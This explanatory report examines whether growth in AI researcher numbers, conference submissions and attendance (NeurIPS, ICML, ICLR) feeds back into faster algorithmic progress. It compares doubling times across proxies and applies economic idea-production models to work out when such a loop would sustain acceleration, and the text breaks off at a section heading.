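# Does growth in the number of AI researchers and in conference attendance feed back into faster AI progress?

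## What would it mean for the growth of AI research to feed on itself?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the search for methods that let computers perform tasks such as recognising images, writing text and proving theorems. The field has grown for more than a decade. Attendance at NeurIPS, one of its largest annual conferences, rose from 1,354 in 2010 to about 26,400 in 2025, and AI systems improved quickly over the same years. The two trends may drive each other, with better AI attracting more researchers and more researchers making AI better sooner. This would be a positive feedback loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a feedback loop as an arrangement in which a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, and notes that most technologies arguably have some. We would therefore learn little from finding a loop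 in AI research, and the harder question is how strong it is.

The hypothesis is a chain of six links:

1. AI improves. A new system does something that earlier ones could not, or does it more cheaply.
2. Money, students and attention arrive. Investors fund companies, universities open posts, and students choose AI over other subjects.
3. Researcher numbers rise, with a delay. A doctorate takes years, though an engineer who changes field may need only months.
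4. The researchers meet, publish and copy one another's work.
5. Better methods follow, because more people have tried more ideas and the good ones have spread.
6. AI improves again, and the chain starts over.

Any link in this feedback loop can be weak. People who join the field may apply existing AI instead of improving it, or they may all try the same idea at once. Funding depends on what investors expect as well as on what AI can already do. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, not customers, pay for most of what AI companies spend. Part of that money buys computer chips instead of paying researchers, so it improves AI by another route.

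### Better methods and more chips

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), progress at the frontier of AI has three inputs: computing power ("compute"), algorithms and data. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress, or improvement in methods, by how much compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance.

Suppose a team trains a model on 100 units of computing power, and it scores 80% on a test. A year later, another team finds a better training method, and its model gets the same score with 50 units. Algorithmic efficiency has doubled. If the first team had instead kept its old method and used 200 units, its model would probably have scored more than 80%, with no gain in efficiency. Users would see a better model either way, so people can't tell from the quality of AI products alone whether better ideas or more chips were responsible. Researchers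 multiply computing power by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". By this measure, 100 units with the new method are equivalent to 200 with the old one.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving roughly every nine months. Single comparisons can mislead, however. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, a model that xAI had released only a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute. In Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), Anson Ho calculates that a fivefold gain every month would compound to an implausible 5 to the power of 12, or about 244 million, in a year. The two models came from companies with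 different methods and data, so the gap between them does not measure the rate of progress.

Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, and he puts 80% credence on a range from twofold to fiftyfold. He also thinks "algorithmic progress" is something of a misnomer, since much of the gain may come from better training data. For a feedback loop that runs through people, the split between methods and data matters much less than the split between methods and chips, because people (and the money that pays them) produce better data too. Chips require factories, electricity and capital, so if they account for most of the improvement in AI, doubling the research workforce could leave the pace of progress almost unchanged.

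### What conferences count

An AI research conference both publishes papers and holds a meeting. Researchers submit papers by a deadline, volunteer reviewers score them, more senior researchers weigh the reviews, and the programme chairs make the final selection. Researchers whose papers are accepted present them, mostly as posters, alongside invited talks, tutorials and smaller workshops on single topics. NeurIPS (2026) opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December.

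A conference's submissions, acceptances and attendance measure different things, though people often use them interchangeably as signs of growth. Submissions are the papers sent in, acceptances are the papers the conference agreed to publish, and attendance is a count of people, many of whom wrote no paper. For its 2025 meeting, NeurIPS (2025) reported 21,575 submissions, 5,290 acceptances and approximately 26,382 registrants.

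Submissions can grow much faster than the number of people who write them. In *Position*, a critique of the way AI conferences work, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) calculated that the number of AI papers per university faculty member in the area more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 a year. Authors also resubmit rejected papers to other conferences, so adding submissions across conferences counts some papers more than once.

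Acceptances follow submissions closely, because conferences tend to accept a similar share each year. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports an acceptance rate of 24.52%, on par with earlier years, and says venue space played a negligible part in decisions. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, accepted 4,089 of 16,092 papers in 2026, and its rate has stayed in the low-to-mid 20% range while submissions more than doubled in five years, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). A rising count of accepted papers is therefore poor evidence of a rising rate of discovery. Good ideas may have grown exactly in step with submissions, but a habit of accepting about a quarter of whatever is submitted would produce the same numbers.

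Conference attendance depends on the venue, the city and the option to watch from home. ICML (2026), another large general conference, had 20,456 people on site in Seoul and sold out its general registration for the first time, so its count reflects capacity rather than demand. At ICLR (2026), which covers similar topics, participation fell to 9,954 from 11,137 in Singapore the year before, but it would be odd to infer that AI research had shrunk by a tenth. Online access also makes the figures harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues use 13,307 as the actual attendance of NeurIPS 2024, while the organisers list 19,756 for the same hybrid event. Attendance doesn't match authorship either, since ICML (2026) told authors in a registration notice that they could publish without coming to Seoul.

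At best, each of these numbers is a proxy for the number of people doing research, which is one part of research effort, along with computing power for experiments and whatever else goes into finding better methods.

### Three things "self-reinforcing" can mean

The weakest version of the claim that the growth of AI research is self-reinforcing is that two trends rise together. Growth figures can show this, but they can't show that either trend causes the other, because a third factor may drive both. Computing power is the obvious candidate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite growth of about 4.1 times a year in the compute budgets of notable models, and argue that this growth, more than a steady flow of new ideas, may explain most measured algorithmic progress. In their extrapolation, two changes account for 88% of the efficiency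 gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer used in current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as models get bigger, so measured efficiency would have kept rising for anyone who kept buying chips, even without further discoveries.

If they are right, the same investment could have funded the hiring of researchers and produced the measured efficiency gains, with neither having much effect on the other. Their evidence is not conclusive. Ho points out that they ran experiments at no more than 10^18 operations and extrapolated to 10^23. People also had to invent the transformer. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust arguments that one trend caused another because the two rose together. Chen and colleagues, for example, suggest that large language models probably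 drove the surge in AI papers in 2023 and 2024. This is plausible, but the timing would look much the same if investment had driven both the models and the papers.

A stronger meaning is that the loop amplifies growth that comes from somewhere else. Evidence for this has to show that researcher numbers and AI progress each affect the other, and by how much. Economists measure the size of such an effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more researchers eventually yield 0.5% higher algorithmic efficiency, that elasticity is 0.5. The loop needs one elasticity from researchers to efficiency (the returns to research) and another from efficiency back to researcher numbers (the recruitment response). The strength of the loop is the product of the two, which is the share of an initial percentage increase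 that comes back after one trip round the loop.

Suppose that share is one half, and a government scheme adds 10% to the number of researchers. The better AI they produce attracts another 5%, whose work attracts another 2.5%, and so on until the total increase settles at 20%, double the scheme's direct effect. If outside funding instead adds 10% every year, the field ends up growing by about 20% a year, faster than it otherwise would, but without accelerating. Two kinds of event would help to measure this loop, but both are rare. The first is a change in researcher numbers for reasons unrelated to AI's progress, such as a new visa rule. The second is an advance in AI that changes recruitment while budgets and wages stay the same.

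The strongest meaning is self-sustaining acceleration, in which growth speeds up even when nothing outside the loop is growing. This requires the share of growth that comes back to exceed one, so that 10% returns as 12% and 12% as 14.4%. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives an example of a feedback loop that doesn't accelerate. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of them, so its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. If 400 units of input produce 40 of output, inputs grow by 4 units, again 1%. Growth speeds up only if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. With 80 units of output from 400 of input, it reaches 2%, and with 320 from 800, it reaches 4%.

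Forethought uses human population growth as a historical example. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the common era, and later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth sped up because more people grew more food and also found better ways to grow it. Forethought adds that no such process accelerates forever, because returns diminish as a system nears its physical limits.

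Amplification is easy to mistake for self-sustaining acceleration, especially when outside inputs are growing as fast as they have in AI. A period of faster progress would be weak evidence if spending had also risen faster. Good evidence would be a period in which progress sped up while outside inputs stayed constant, or separate estimates of each link in the loop whose product was above one. Which inputs count as outside depends on the loop. Cunningham and colleagues hold human labour fixed in their test because the loop they study runs through AI systems that do research. A test of a loop that runs through recruitment has to let researcher numbers change and hold outside money and the supply of chips fixed, so the same decade of data could pass one test and fail the other.

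### Why forecasters need to know

Many AI forecasts extend recent growth rates, and whether that is reasonable depends on what produced those rates. If a common cause, perhaps spending on chips, raised both researcher numbers and efficiency, forecasters should study that cause and can mostly ignore conference attendance. If a feedback loop only amplifies an outside push, present rates would be a fair guide only while that push keeps growing. If the loop can sustain acceleration by itself, extending the past trend would give forecasts that are too low.

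The other reason is that hiring has to slow at some point. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. A firm of 5,000 people growing at that rate for five more years would employ between 160,000 and 1.2 million. Cunningham and colleagues also note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady improvement has required ever more research effort, which suggests that a workforce of constant size would make slower and slower progress.

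Suppose a field's headcount has doubled every year and now stands at 1,000. Its members have put in about 2,000 researcher-years (1,000 this year, 500 last year, 250 the year before, and so on). Suppose also that efficiency doubles each time this total doubles, which matches the rough value that Cunningham and colleagues use for returns to research. While the headcount keeps doubling every year, so do the total and efficiency. If the headcount instead stays at 1,000, the next 2,000 researcher-years take two years to accumulate, so the next doubling of efficiency takes two years, the one after that four, and the one after that eight. Progress slows even though nobody has left the field or become worse at the job. More computing power for experiments could make up some of the shortfall, as could AI systems that do research.

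## How fast have the numbers of researchers, papers and conference attendees grown?

No single count covers everyone who does AI research. The available figures count people at meetings, papers, patents, software projects and company staff, and they imply very different rates of growth. Converting each one into a doubling time, the number of years a series takes to double at its average rate, makes them comparable. For a series that goes from N₀ to N₁ in t years:

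doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln(N₁ / N₀)

NeurIPS attendance rose from 1,354 in 2010 to about 26,382 in 2025. This 19.5-fold increase means attendance doubled every 3.5 years on average, or grew by about 22% a year. These averages use only the first and last years, so an unusual year at either end can distort them badly.

### Conference attendance

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has the widest attendance count. It lists about 101,000 attendees at major AI conferences in 2025. NeurIPS accounted for about a quarter of the total, while KR, a small conference on knowledge representation, drew about 180.

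This total is a better guide to the size of the field's meetings than to their growth. The report lists 16 conferences, but its individual conference figures add up to the total only if ACL, a large meeting on language processing, counts as a seventeenth. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) reproduces the previous edition of the same series, which covered 13 conferences up to 2024, so joining the two editions would make the added conferences look like growth. ICCV, a computer vision conference, meets only in odd-numbered years, so its 7,730 attendees in 2025 had no counterpart in 2024.

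The organisers' own records are easier to compare from year to year. The figures below come from the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR fact sheets and include online attendees.

| Year | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8,648 | 5,019 | 1,950 | 15,617 |
| 2019 | 13,000 | 6,483 | 2,600 | 22,083 |
| 2020 (all online) | 22,823 | 10,806 | 5,600 | 39,229 |
| 2021 (all online) | 17,091 | 8,863 | 6,300 | 32,254 |
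| 2022 (ICLR online) | 15,390 | 7,103 | 5,200 | 27,693 |
| 2023 | 16,382 | 7,921 | 3,758 | 28,061 |
| 2024 | 19,756 | 9,095 | 6,533 | 35,384 |
| 2025 | 26,382 | over 8,000 | 11,137 | about 45,500 |
| 2026 | opens 6 December | 22,789 | 9,954 | |

When the pandemic moved all three conferences online in 2020, their combined attendance rose by 78% in a year. By 2022 it had fallen by 29% from that peak, and it did not pass the 2020 level until 2025. The online format let people who already followed the research attend without a flight, hotel or visa, so the rise and fall in attendance do not reflect equally large changes in the size of the field. Stanford HAI attributes a spike in ICML attendance in 2021 to the online format, though ICML's own record shows the peak in 2020.

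The estimated growth rate therefore depends heavily on the starting year. Measured to 2025, the combined attendance of the three conferences has a doubling time of 5.8 years from 2019, 23 years from 2020 and 4.2 years from 2022. The 2019 starting point is probably the most defensible, because it was the last year before the disruption, and it gives much slower growth than in the 2010s. NeurIPS attendance had a doubling time of 2.8 years between 2010 and 2019, and 5.9 years between 2019 and 2025.

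ICML counted 22,789 attendees when it opened in July 2026, up from a little over 8,000 in 2025. Its attendance doubled about every 4.7 years from 2017 to 2025, but including 2026 shortens the doubling time to 2.8 years. At ICLR, attendance fell by 11% in 2026 while submissions rose by 68%.

### Papers submitted to conferences

Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, an unofficial tally named after NeurIPS's old acronym, goes back to 1987. NeurIPS published about 150 papers a year through most of the 1990s, so the field has not always grown rapidly. Submissions rose from 1,219 in 2010 to 15,671 in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025. From 2010 to 2025 they doubled every 3.6 years on average, almost the same rate as attendance, but the pace was uneven. The doubling time was 8.7 years from 2010 to 2014 and 2.4 years from 2014 to 2020. Submissions barely changed from 2020 to 2022, then grew with a doubling time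 of 2.9 years from 2022 to 2025.

Other large conferences have grown faster recently. CVPR 2026 had 16,092 submissions, 24% more than CVPR 2025, according to the Computer Vision Foundation. At that rate, submissions would double in 3.2 years. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives 7,262 submissions for ICLR 2024 and 11,603 for ICLR 2025. ICLR reports 19,525 for 2026, which makes the doubling time from 2024 to 2026 1.4 years. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that initial submissions to AAAI, a general AI conference, rose from approximately 15,000 for 2025 to more than 30,000 for 2026.

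ICLR 2027 may be the most extreme case. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for reorganising peer review, cites a news report that submissions will probably pass 60,000, about three times the 2026 figure. The number of researchers can't plausibly have tripled in a year. For 2027, ICLR has also limited each author to 20 submissions and restricted authors who have never published at a major venue. CVPR has set a cap of 25. These rules will make future submission counts harder to compare with earlier ones.

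The definition of a submission varies too. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026), only 13,763 of ICLR's 19,525 valid submissions in 2026 received a decision, because authors withdrew the others or the organisers rejected them without full review. ICLR accepted 27% of all valid submissions, or 39% of those that received a decision. For ICML 2026, the organisers' fact sheet gives 24,661 submissions, while *Rejoinder* (2026), a paper on an ICML peer-review experiment, gives 26,600 valid ones. The two figures differ by about 8%, which is more than AI publications as a whole grew in 2024. *Rejoinder* also calls the conference the largest in the history of machine learning and AI, though AAAI had already received over 30,000 initial submissions.

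### Publications, patents and code

Stanford HAI estimates that English-language AI publications in computer science rose from roughly 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024. They grew by about 9% a year on average, doubling every 8.2 years, but by only 6.3% in 2024. The count uses OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, and a program that assigns topics to each paper from its title and abstract.

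Over exactly the same years, 2013 to 2024, NeurIPS submissions doubled every 3.2 years and attendance every 3.3, so the different time spans can't explain the gap. One reason may be that prestigious conferences have taken a larger share of the literature. Conference papers fell from 36.6% of AI publications in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024, which means that their number rose only from about 37,000 to about 62,000. NeurIPS's accepted papers went from 360 to 4,035 in the same period. Some of the papers now at NeurIPS would probably have appeared at lesser-known conferences in 2013, and when an author moves from one conference to another, the field has not gained a researcher. (Stanford HAI warns that recent conference shares may be too low, because papers often appear as preprints before a conference publishes them.)

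The publication count is also very broad. Only about 34,000 of the 2024 papers, or 13%, were about generative AI, which includes large language models. Much of the rest may have little to do with the systems people have in mind when they talk about fast AI progress.

AI patents and software projects have grown faster than papers. Patent offices granted 3,866 AI patents in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024, doubling every 2.8 years on average, although growth in 2024 was 8.2%. China accounted for 74% of the 2024 total, so these figures partly reflect how much Chinese firms and universities patent. AI-related projects on GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code, grew from 1,549 in 2011 to about 5.6 million in 2025, doubling every 1.2 years on average. Most are personal or experimental, and only 206,880 have ten or more stars, the site's equivalent of a bookmark.

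### People

Staff at the leading AI companies are the fastest-growing group in these data. Cunningham and colleagues cite two- to threefold annual growth, which means the number of staff doubles every seven and a half to twelve months. This figure covers a short boom at a few firms, so it is not directly comparable with a 15-year average for the whole field.

Counting conference reviewers gives another partial count of researchers, since reviewers are identifiable people and most have done research. ICLR's list of reviewers grew from 8,950 in 2024 to 18,325 in 2025 and 21,674 in 2026, a doubling time of 1.6 years. But conferences now ask authors to supply a reviewer for each paper, so more submissions lead to a longer list even if the field has not grown. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* counts 18,054 people who reviewed for ICLR 2026, about 3,600 fewer than ICLR lists.

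### The doubling times compared

| Series | Period | Change | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff, leading AI companies | 2023–2025 | 2- to 3-fold a year | 0.6–1.0 |
| AAAI submissions | 2025–2026 | 15,000 to over 30,000 | about 1 |
| AI projects on GitHub | 2011–2025 | 1,549 to 5.6 million | 1.2 |
| ICLR submissions | 2024–2026 | 7,262 to 19,525 | 1.4 |
| ICLR reviewers | 2024–2026 | 8,950 to 21,674 | 1.6 |
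| AI patents granted | 2010–2024 | 3,866 to 131,121 | 2.8 |
| ICML attendance | 2017–2026 | 2,429 to 22,789 | 2.8 |
| CVPR submissions | 2025–2026 | up 24% | 3.2 |
| ICLR attendance | 2018–2026 | 1,950 to 9,954 | 3.4 |
| NeurIPS attendance | 2010–2025 | 1,354 to 26,382 | 3.5 |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2010–2025 | 1,219 to 21,575 | 3.6 |
| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR attendance | 2018–2025 | 15,617 to about 45,500 | 4.5 |
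| AI publications | 2013–2024 | 102,000 to 258,000 | 8.2 |

The longest doubling time is about 13 times the shortest. Part of the gap arises because most of the shortest doubling times are based on two or three recent years. But much of it remains when the years match, as the comparison between NeurIPS and all AI publications shows.

The choice of proxy for researcher numbers can by itself change an estimate of the loop's strength by a factor of ten. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, roughly the rate that Cunningham and colleagues estimate since GPT-2. Using publications as the proxy would then give about 11 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of researchers, while NeurIPS attendance would give nearly 5 and company staff about 1. These ratios ignore computing power and assume that researchers caused all of the progress, so they aren't estimates of the returns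 to research.

### What attendance misses

Attendance totals combine people who attended in person with online participants who may have watched a single talk. At ICLR in 2026, 2,900 of the 9,954 participants (29%) were online. At ICML, the online share was 31% in 2022 and 10% in 2026. ICML's in-person attendance followed a different pattern from its total attendance. It barely grew between 2019 and 2023, from 6,483 to 6,872, then roughly tripled to 20,456 by 2026. The categories can also be unclear. The 2025 NeurIPS figures for San Diego, Mexico City and online registrants add up to 27,329, about 950 more than the stated total.

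Venue size also limits attendance. ICML capped in-person registration for 2026 slightly below the building's legal limit and held back places for authors, sponsors and workshop organisers. For its three-city meeting in 2026, NeurIPS (2026) guaranteed one place per accepted paper in its core tracks, with most other people relying on first-come registration and waiting lists, so final attendance will depend heavily on how much space the organisers booked. Demand for workshops also exceeds the available space. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than in 2025, and accepted 102.

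Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese trade press, reported that Chinese researchers submitted the most papers to IJCAI, a long-running general AI conference, but that visas kept them from attending in matching numbers. ICLR 2026 fits this pattern. It had 2,375 participants from the United States and 1,804 from China, whereas China's share of 2024 publications in Stanford HAI's data was more than twice the American share (17.8% against 7.3%), although the country of 39% of the papers is unknown.

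### What paper counts miss

The number of papers can grow without any new researchers. Six people who work in three fixed pairs, with one paper per pair, produce three papers. If every possible pair writes one, the same six people produce 15. Conferences have capped submissions at 20 or 25 per author, which suggests that some people submit close to that many. Greater use of AI in writing and research also increases the number of papers without adding researchers, and *Rejoinder* attributes part of the growth in submissions to it.

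Chen and colleagues calculated that papers per faculty member had doubled, which gives some idea of the size of this problem. If output per person had doubled across the whole field between 2013 and 2024, the 2.5-fold rise in AI publications would correspond to only about 26% more people, and at that rate the number of researchers would take over 30 years to double. This surely underestimates the growth in researchers, because much of a professor's extra output comes from having more students, who are researchers too. Still, the doubling time for publications could be shorter than the doubling time for researchers, even though it is the longest in the table.

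Resubmission inflates conference submission counts further. Suppose each conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, and a rejected paper has the same chance at the next one. Each paper is then submitted 1.75 times on average if authors give up after two attempts, and about 2.7 times if they give up after four. Going from two attempts to four would raise submissions across all conferences by 56% with no new papers or authors. More persistent authors may be one reason submissions have grown so quickly, but the conferences' published totals don't separate new papers from resubmitted ones.

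### What staff counts miss

A company's total headcount can exaggerate the growth in its research effort, because it includes sales, legal and support staff, whose numbers tend to rise quickly once a firm has products to sell. If a firm grows from 1,000 employees, 500 of them researchers, to 3,000 employees, 900 of them researchers, its headcount triples while its research staff grows by 80%. A company can also grow by hiring people already in the field. When a professor joins an AI company, the number of researchers in the field stays the same, although the professor may gain access to far more computing power.

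Staff counts do have one advantage over paper counts, because they include people whose work is kept secret. Companies have good commercial reasons not to publish their best training methods, and the publication record suggests that they increasingly don't. In Stanford HAI's data, industry produced 11.5% of AI publications in 2024. Its contribution to the year's 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, even as its share of notable new models kept growing. Recent papers are still accumulating citations, so the most-cited figures may change. But if the trend is real, publication counts increasingly miss the researchers closest to the frontier, while staff counts include them along with all other employees.

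## How do economists model a loop between researchers and ideas?

Economists studied this kind of feedback long before the AI boom to explain why living standards keep rising. In their models, A is an economy's productivity, or how much it produces from a given amount of labour and machinery. The same equations apply to a single technology, so A can also stand for algorithmic efficiency and L for the number of researchers.

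### From a fixed workforce to a growing one

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, started from the premise that ideas, unlike most goods, can be used by one person without becoming less available to others. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive and builds a factory that makes 100,000 drives a year. A second factory doubles the storage the firm produces, with no extra design work. If the firm also doubles its engineering time and gets a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories produce three times the original amount of storage. Doubling every input more than doubles the output because both factories use the same design. Any number of teams can likewise use a published method for training AI models.

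Romer also assumed that researchers build on everything their predecessors found. In his model, the yearly gain in A is δ × L × A, where δ is a constant for researchers' productivity and L measures their total trained skill rather than their number. An engineer today finds more than an equally educated engineer did a century ago because she can use all the knowledge added since. Dividing the yearly gain by A gives a growth rate of δ × L. If average skill stays the same, a fixed number of researchers therefore produces steady growth forever, and doubling the number doubles the growth rate. If this held for AI and the field doubled in size, an efficiency doubling time of nine months would fall to four and a half.

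This result requires the yearly gain to be exactly proportional to A. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the proportional form partly because it simplified the algebra and partly because he saw no recent evidence that research opportunities were shrinking.

Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised economies contradict the prediction in Romer's model that more research effort brings faster growth. Young (1998), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, also describes how research effort in the rich countries rose after the war while their growth rates stagnated or fell. Jones modified the model so that growth still comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on the growth of the population that supplies the researchers. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth.

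Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the best-known case. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that this doubling requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density grew by a steady 35% a year over that period. Under Romer's law, 18 times the research effort would have made it grow 18 times as fast. Research productivity, defined in the paper as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in research productivity across a wide range of industries, products and firms.

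Young offered another explanation for why growth can stay steady while research effort rises. As an economy expands, it may develop more kinds of product, so each kind has about as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. In AI, the equivalent would be newcomers opening new subfields without speeding up progress in any existing one. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains that he and his co-authors studied individual products partly to test this idea. Research productivity fell within single technologies and crops too, which counts against Young's explanation, at least as a complete account.

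### The law of idea production

The equation that economists now use has two parameters that Romer's lacked. In the form that Cunningham and colleagues use for AI, it is:

yearly gain in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = L^λ × A^(−β)

The parameter λ describes crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.7, doubling them raises the rate only 1.62 times, because some people duplicate each other's work. The parameter β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate that a fixed workforce can achieve by 2^(−β). Romer's model is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, so past progress never makes further growth harder. If β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help a fixed workforce make larger yearly gains, but those gains grow more slowly than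 A. If β is above 1, the yearly gains shrink as A grows.

Estimates of β vary widely. The table uses the values that Jones reports from his work with Bloom, which assume that λ is 1.

| Case | β | r = λ/β | Fall in a fixed workforce's growth rate after A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 5 | 13% |
| Whole US economy | 3 | 0.33 | 88% |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | about 0.15 | about 99% |

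The returns to research, r, follow from the condition for steady growth. If g_A is constant, L^λ × A^(−β) must be constant too, so the growth in researchers has to offset the growing difficulty exactly. That requires λ × g_L = β × g_A, where g_L is the growth rate of researcher numbers, and therefore:

g_A = (λ/β) × g_L = r × g_L

For Moore's law, research effort rose 18-fold over roughly four decades, or about 7% a year. Dividing the 35% annual growth in chip density by 7% gives the r of 5 in the table. Moore's law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, but it also has by far the highest returns to research among these cases. Each doubling of research effort still brought about five doublings of chip density, though the effort had to keep growing. Likewise, falling research productivity in AI would not show that the returns to research are low.

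When hiring stops, progress slows, as it did for the field whose headcount levelled off at 1,000. Jones shows that the slowdown can be very gradual. If productivity is growing at 2% a year and its long-run growth rate is 1%, growth falls halfway to the long-run rate in 14 years with a β of 3, and in 203 years with a β of 0.2.

### How good is the evidence for the law?

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalyzed the US data that Bloom and colleagues used. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. Their own statistical model gave a similar figure, 0.25. But when they tested whether research inputs affected productivity at all, they could not reject a λ of zero (p = 0.13). They concluded that the data alone do not particularly support the belief that a growing number of researchers drove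 US productivity, so anyone who holds it needs independent reasons.

This is a serious problem for a method that divides one growth rate by another, because the division gives a number even when the two series are unrelated. Dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of smartphone sales would also give an apparent r. For AI, we have good independent reason to think λ is above zero, because people invented the methods that made training more efficient. But this doesn't tell us how far above zero λ is, or how much of the efficiency growth came from people rather than experimental compute.

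The data also make it hard to estimate λ and β separately. In the US series, research inputs and productivity rose together with a correlation of 0.974, so Erdil and colleagues estimate that the 67 observations are only as useful as about three for separating the two parameters. When both series grow exponentially, economists can estimate only the ratio r. This is enough to predict steady growth, but λ on its own determines how quickly growth responds to a change in hiring.

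Researchers must also decide whose work L should include. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because they couldn't construct a research series that covered everything relevant, including electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The same difficulty arises in AI, where a count might include only people who work on training methods, or also chip designers, statisticians and the engineers who write the underlying software. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow counts often grow much faster than broad ones in a new field because they start from a lower base, and a faster-growing L gives a lower r.

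### Closing the loop

The law of idea production leaves open where the researchers come from. Jones ties their number to population. For a loop between researchers and AI progress, researcher numbers have to depend on A as well, and a simple way to write this is:

L = e^(mt) × A^η

Here t is time in years and m is the growth in researcher numbers that would happen without algorithmic progress. It might come from new university posts, easier visas or investment that would have arrived anyway. The recruitment response, η, covers only the effect of algorithmic efficiency, so m also includes researchers attracted by AI improvements that came from more chips. An η of 0.4 means that 1% higher efficiency eventually brings in 0.4% more researchers.

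In growth rates, the equation becomes g_L = m + η × g_A. Replacing g_A with r × g_L gives:

g_L = m + rη × g_L

g_L = m / (1 − rη)

g_A = r × m / (1 − rη)

As long as rη is below 1, growth settles at these rates. If efficiency grows faster than its final rate, ideas get harder to find more quickly than new recruits can make up for, so growth slows, and the reverse happens if efficiency grows more slowly. A delay between progress and recruitment, such as the years it takes to finish a doctorate, doesn't change the final rates, but growth takes longer to reach them.

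Suppose that r is 1.4, η is 0.4 and m is 10% a year. Forethought cites 1.4 as an estimate for training image-recognition systems, but the other two values are only illustrative. The loop strength is 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56. The number of researchers then grows by 10% / 0.44, or about 23% a year, and efficiency grows by about 32% a year. (These are continuous rates, so 23% compounds to a little over 25% annually.) The loop more than doubles the growth in researchers, but that growth still depends on the 10% from outside the loop.

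If rη is above 1, growth never settles. The clearest way to see this is to set m to zero, so that nothing outside the loop is growing. L is then A^η, and substituting this into the law gives:

g_A = A^(λη − β)

The growth rate rises with A if the exponent is positive, which is the case exactly when rη exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues use an equivalent condition. They add up the strengths of all the routes by which a higher A affects the next gain in A, and acceleration sustains itself if the sum is above 1. Existing knowledge contributes 1 − β and recruitment contributes λη, so the sum is above 1 whenever λη is above β.

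The table shows what happens after outside growth stops in a field with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, which gives r = 1.4. In every row, the first doubling of efficiency takes two years.

| Recruitment response (η) | Loop strength (rη) | Fifth doubling (years) | Tenth doubling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 45 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| 0.71 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

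A loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still speed up progress substantially. With a strength of 0.56, the tenth doubling takes about eight years instead of 45. Above the threshold, acceleration can be gradual at first. With a strength of 1.12, each doubling takes only 4% less time than the one before. Taken literally, the equation still implies infinite efficiency after about 49 years in that row and less than 10 years in the last. Since efficiency can't become infinite, r or η would have to fall first.

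The recruitment response, η, needed to cross the threshold is 1/r. A technology with the returns of Moore's law would need an η of 0.2. The US economy as a whole would need an η of 3, so each 1% gain in productivity would have to bring in 3% more researchers.

### Why smooth trends can't reveal the loop's strength

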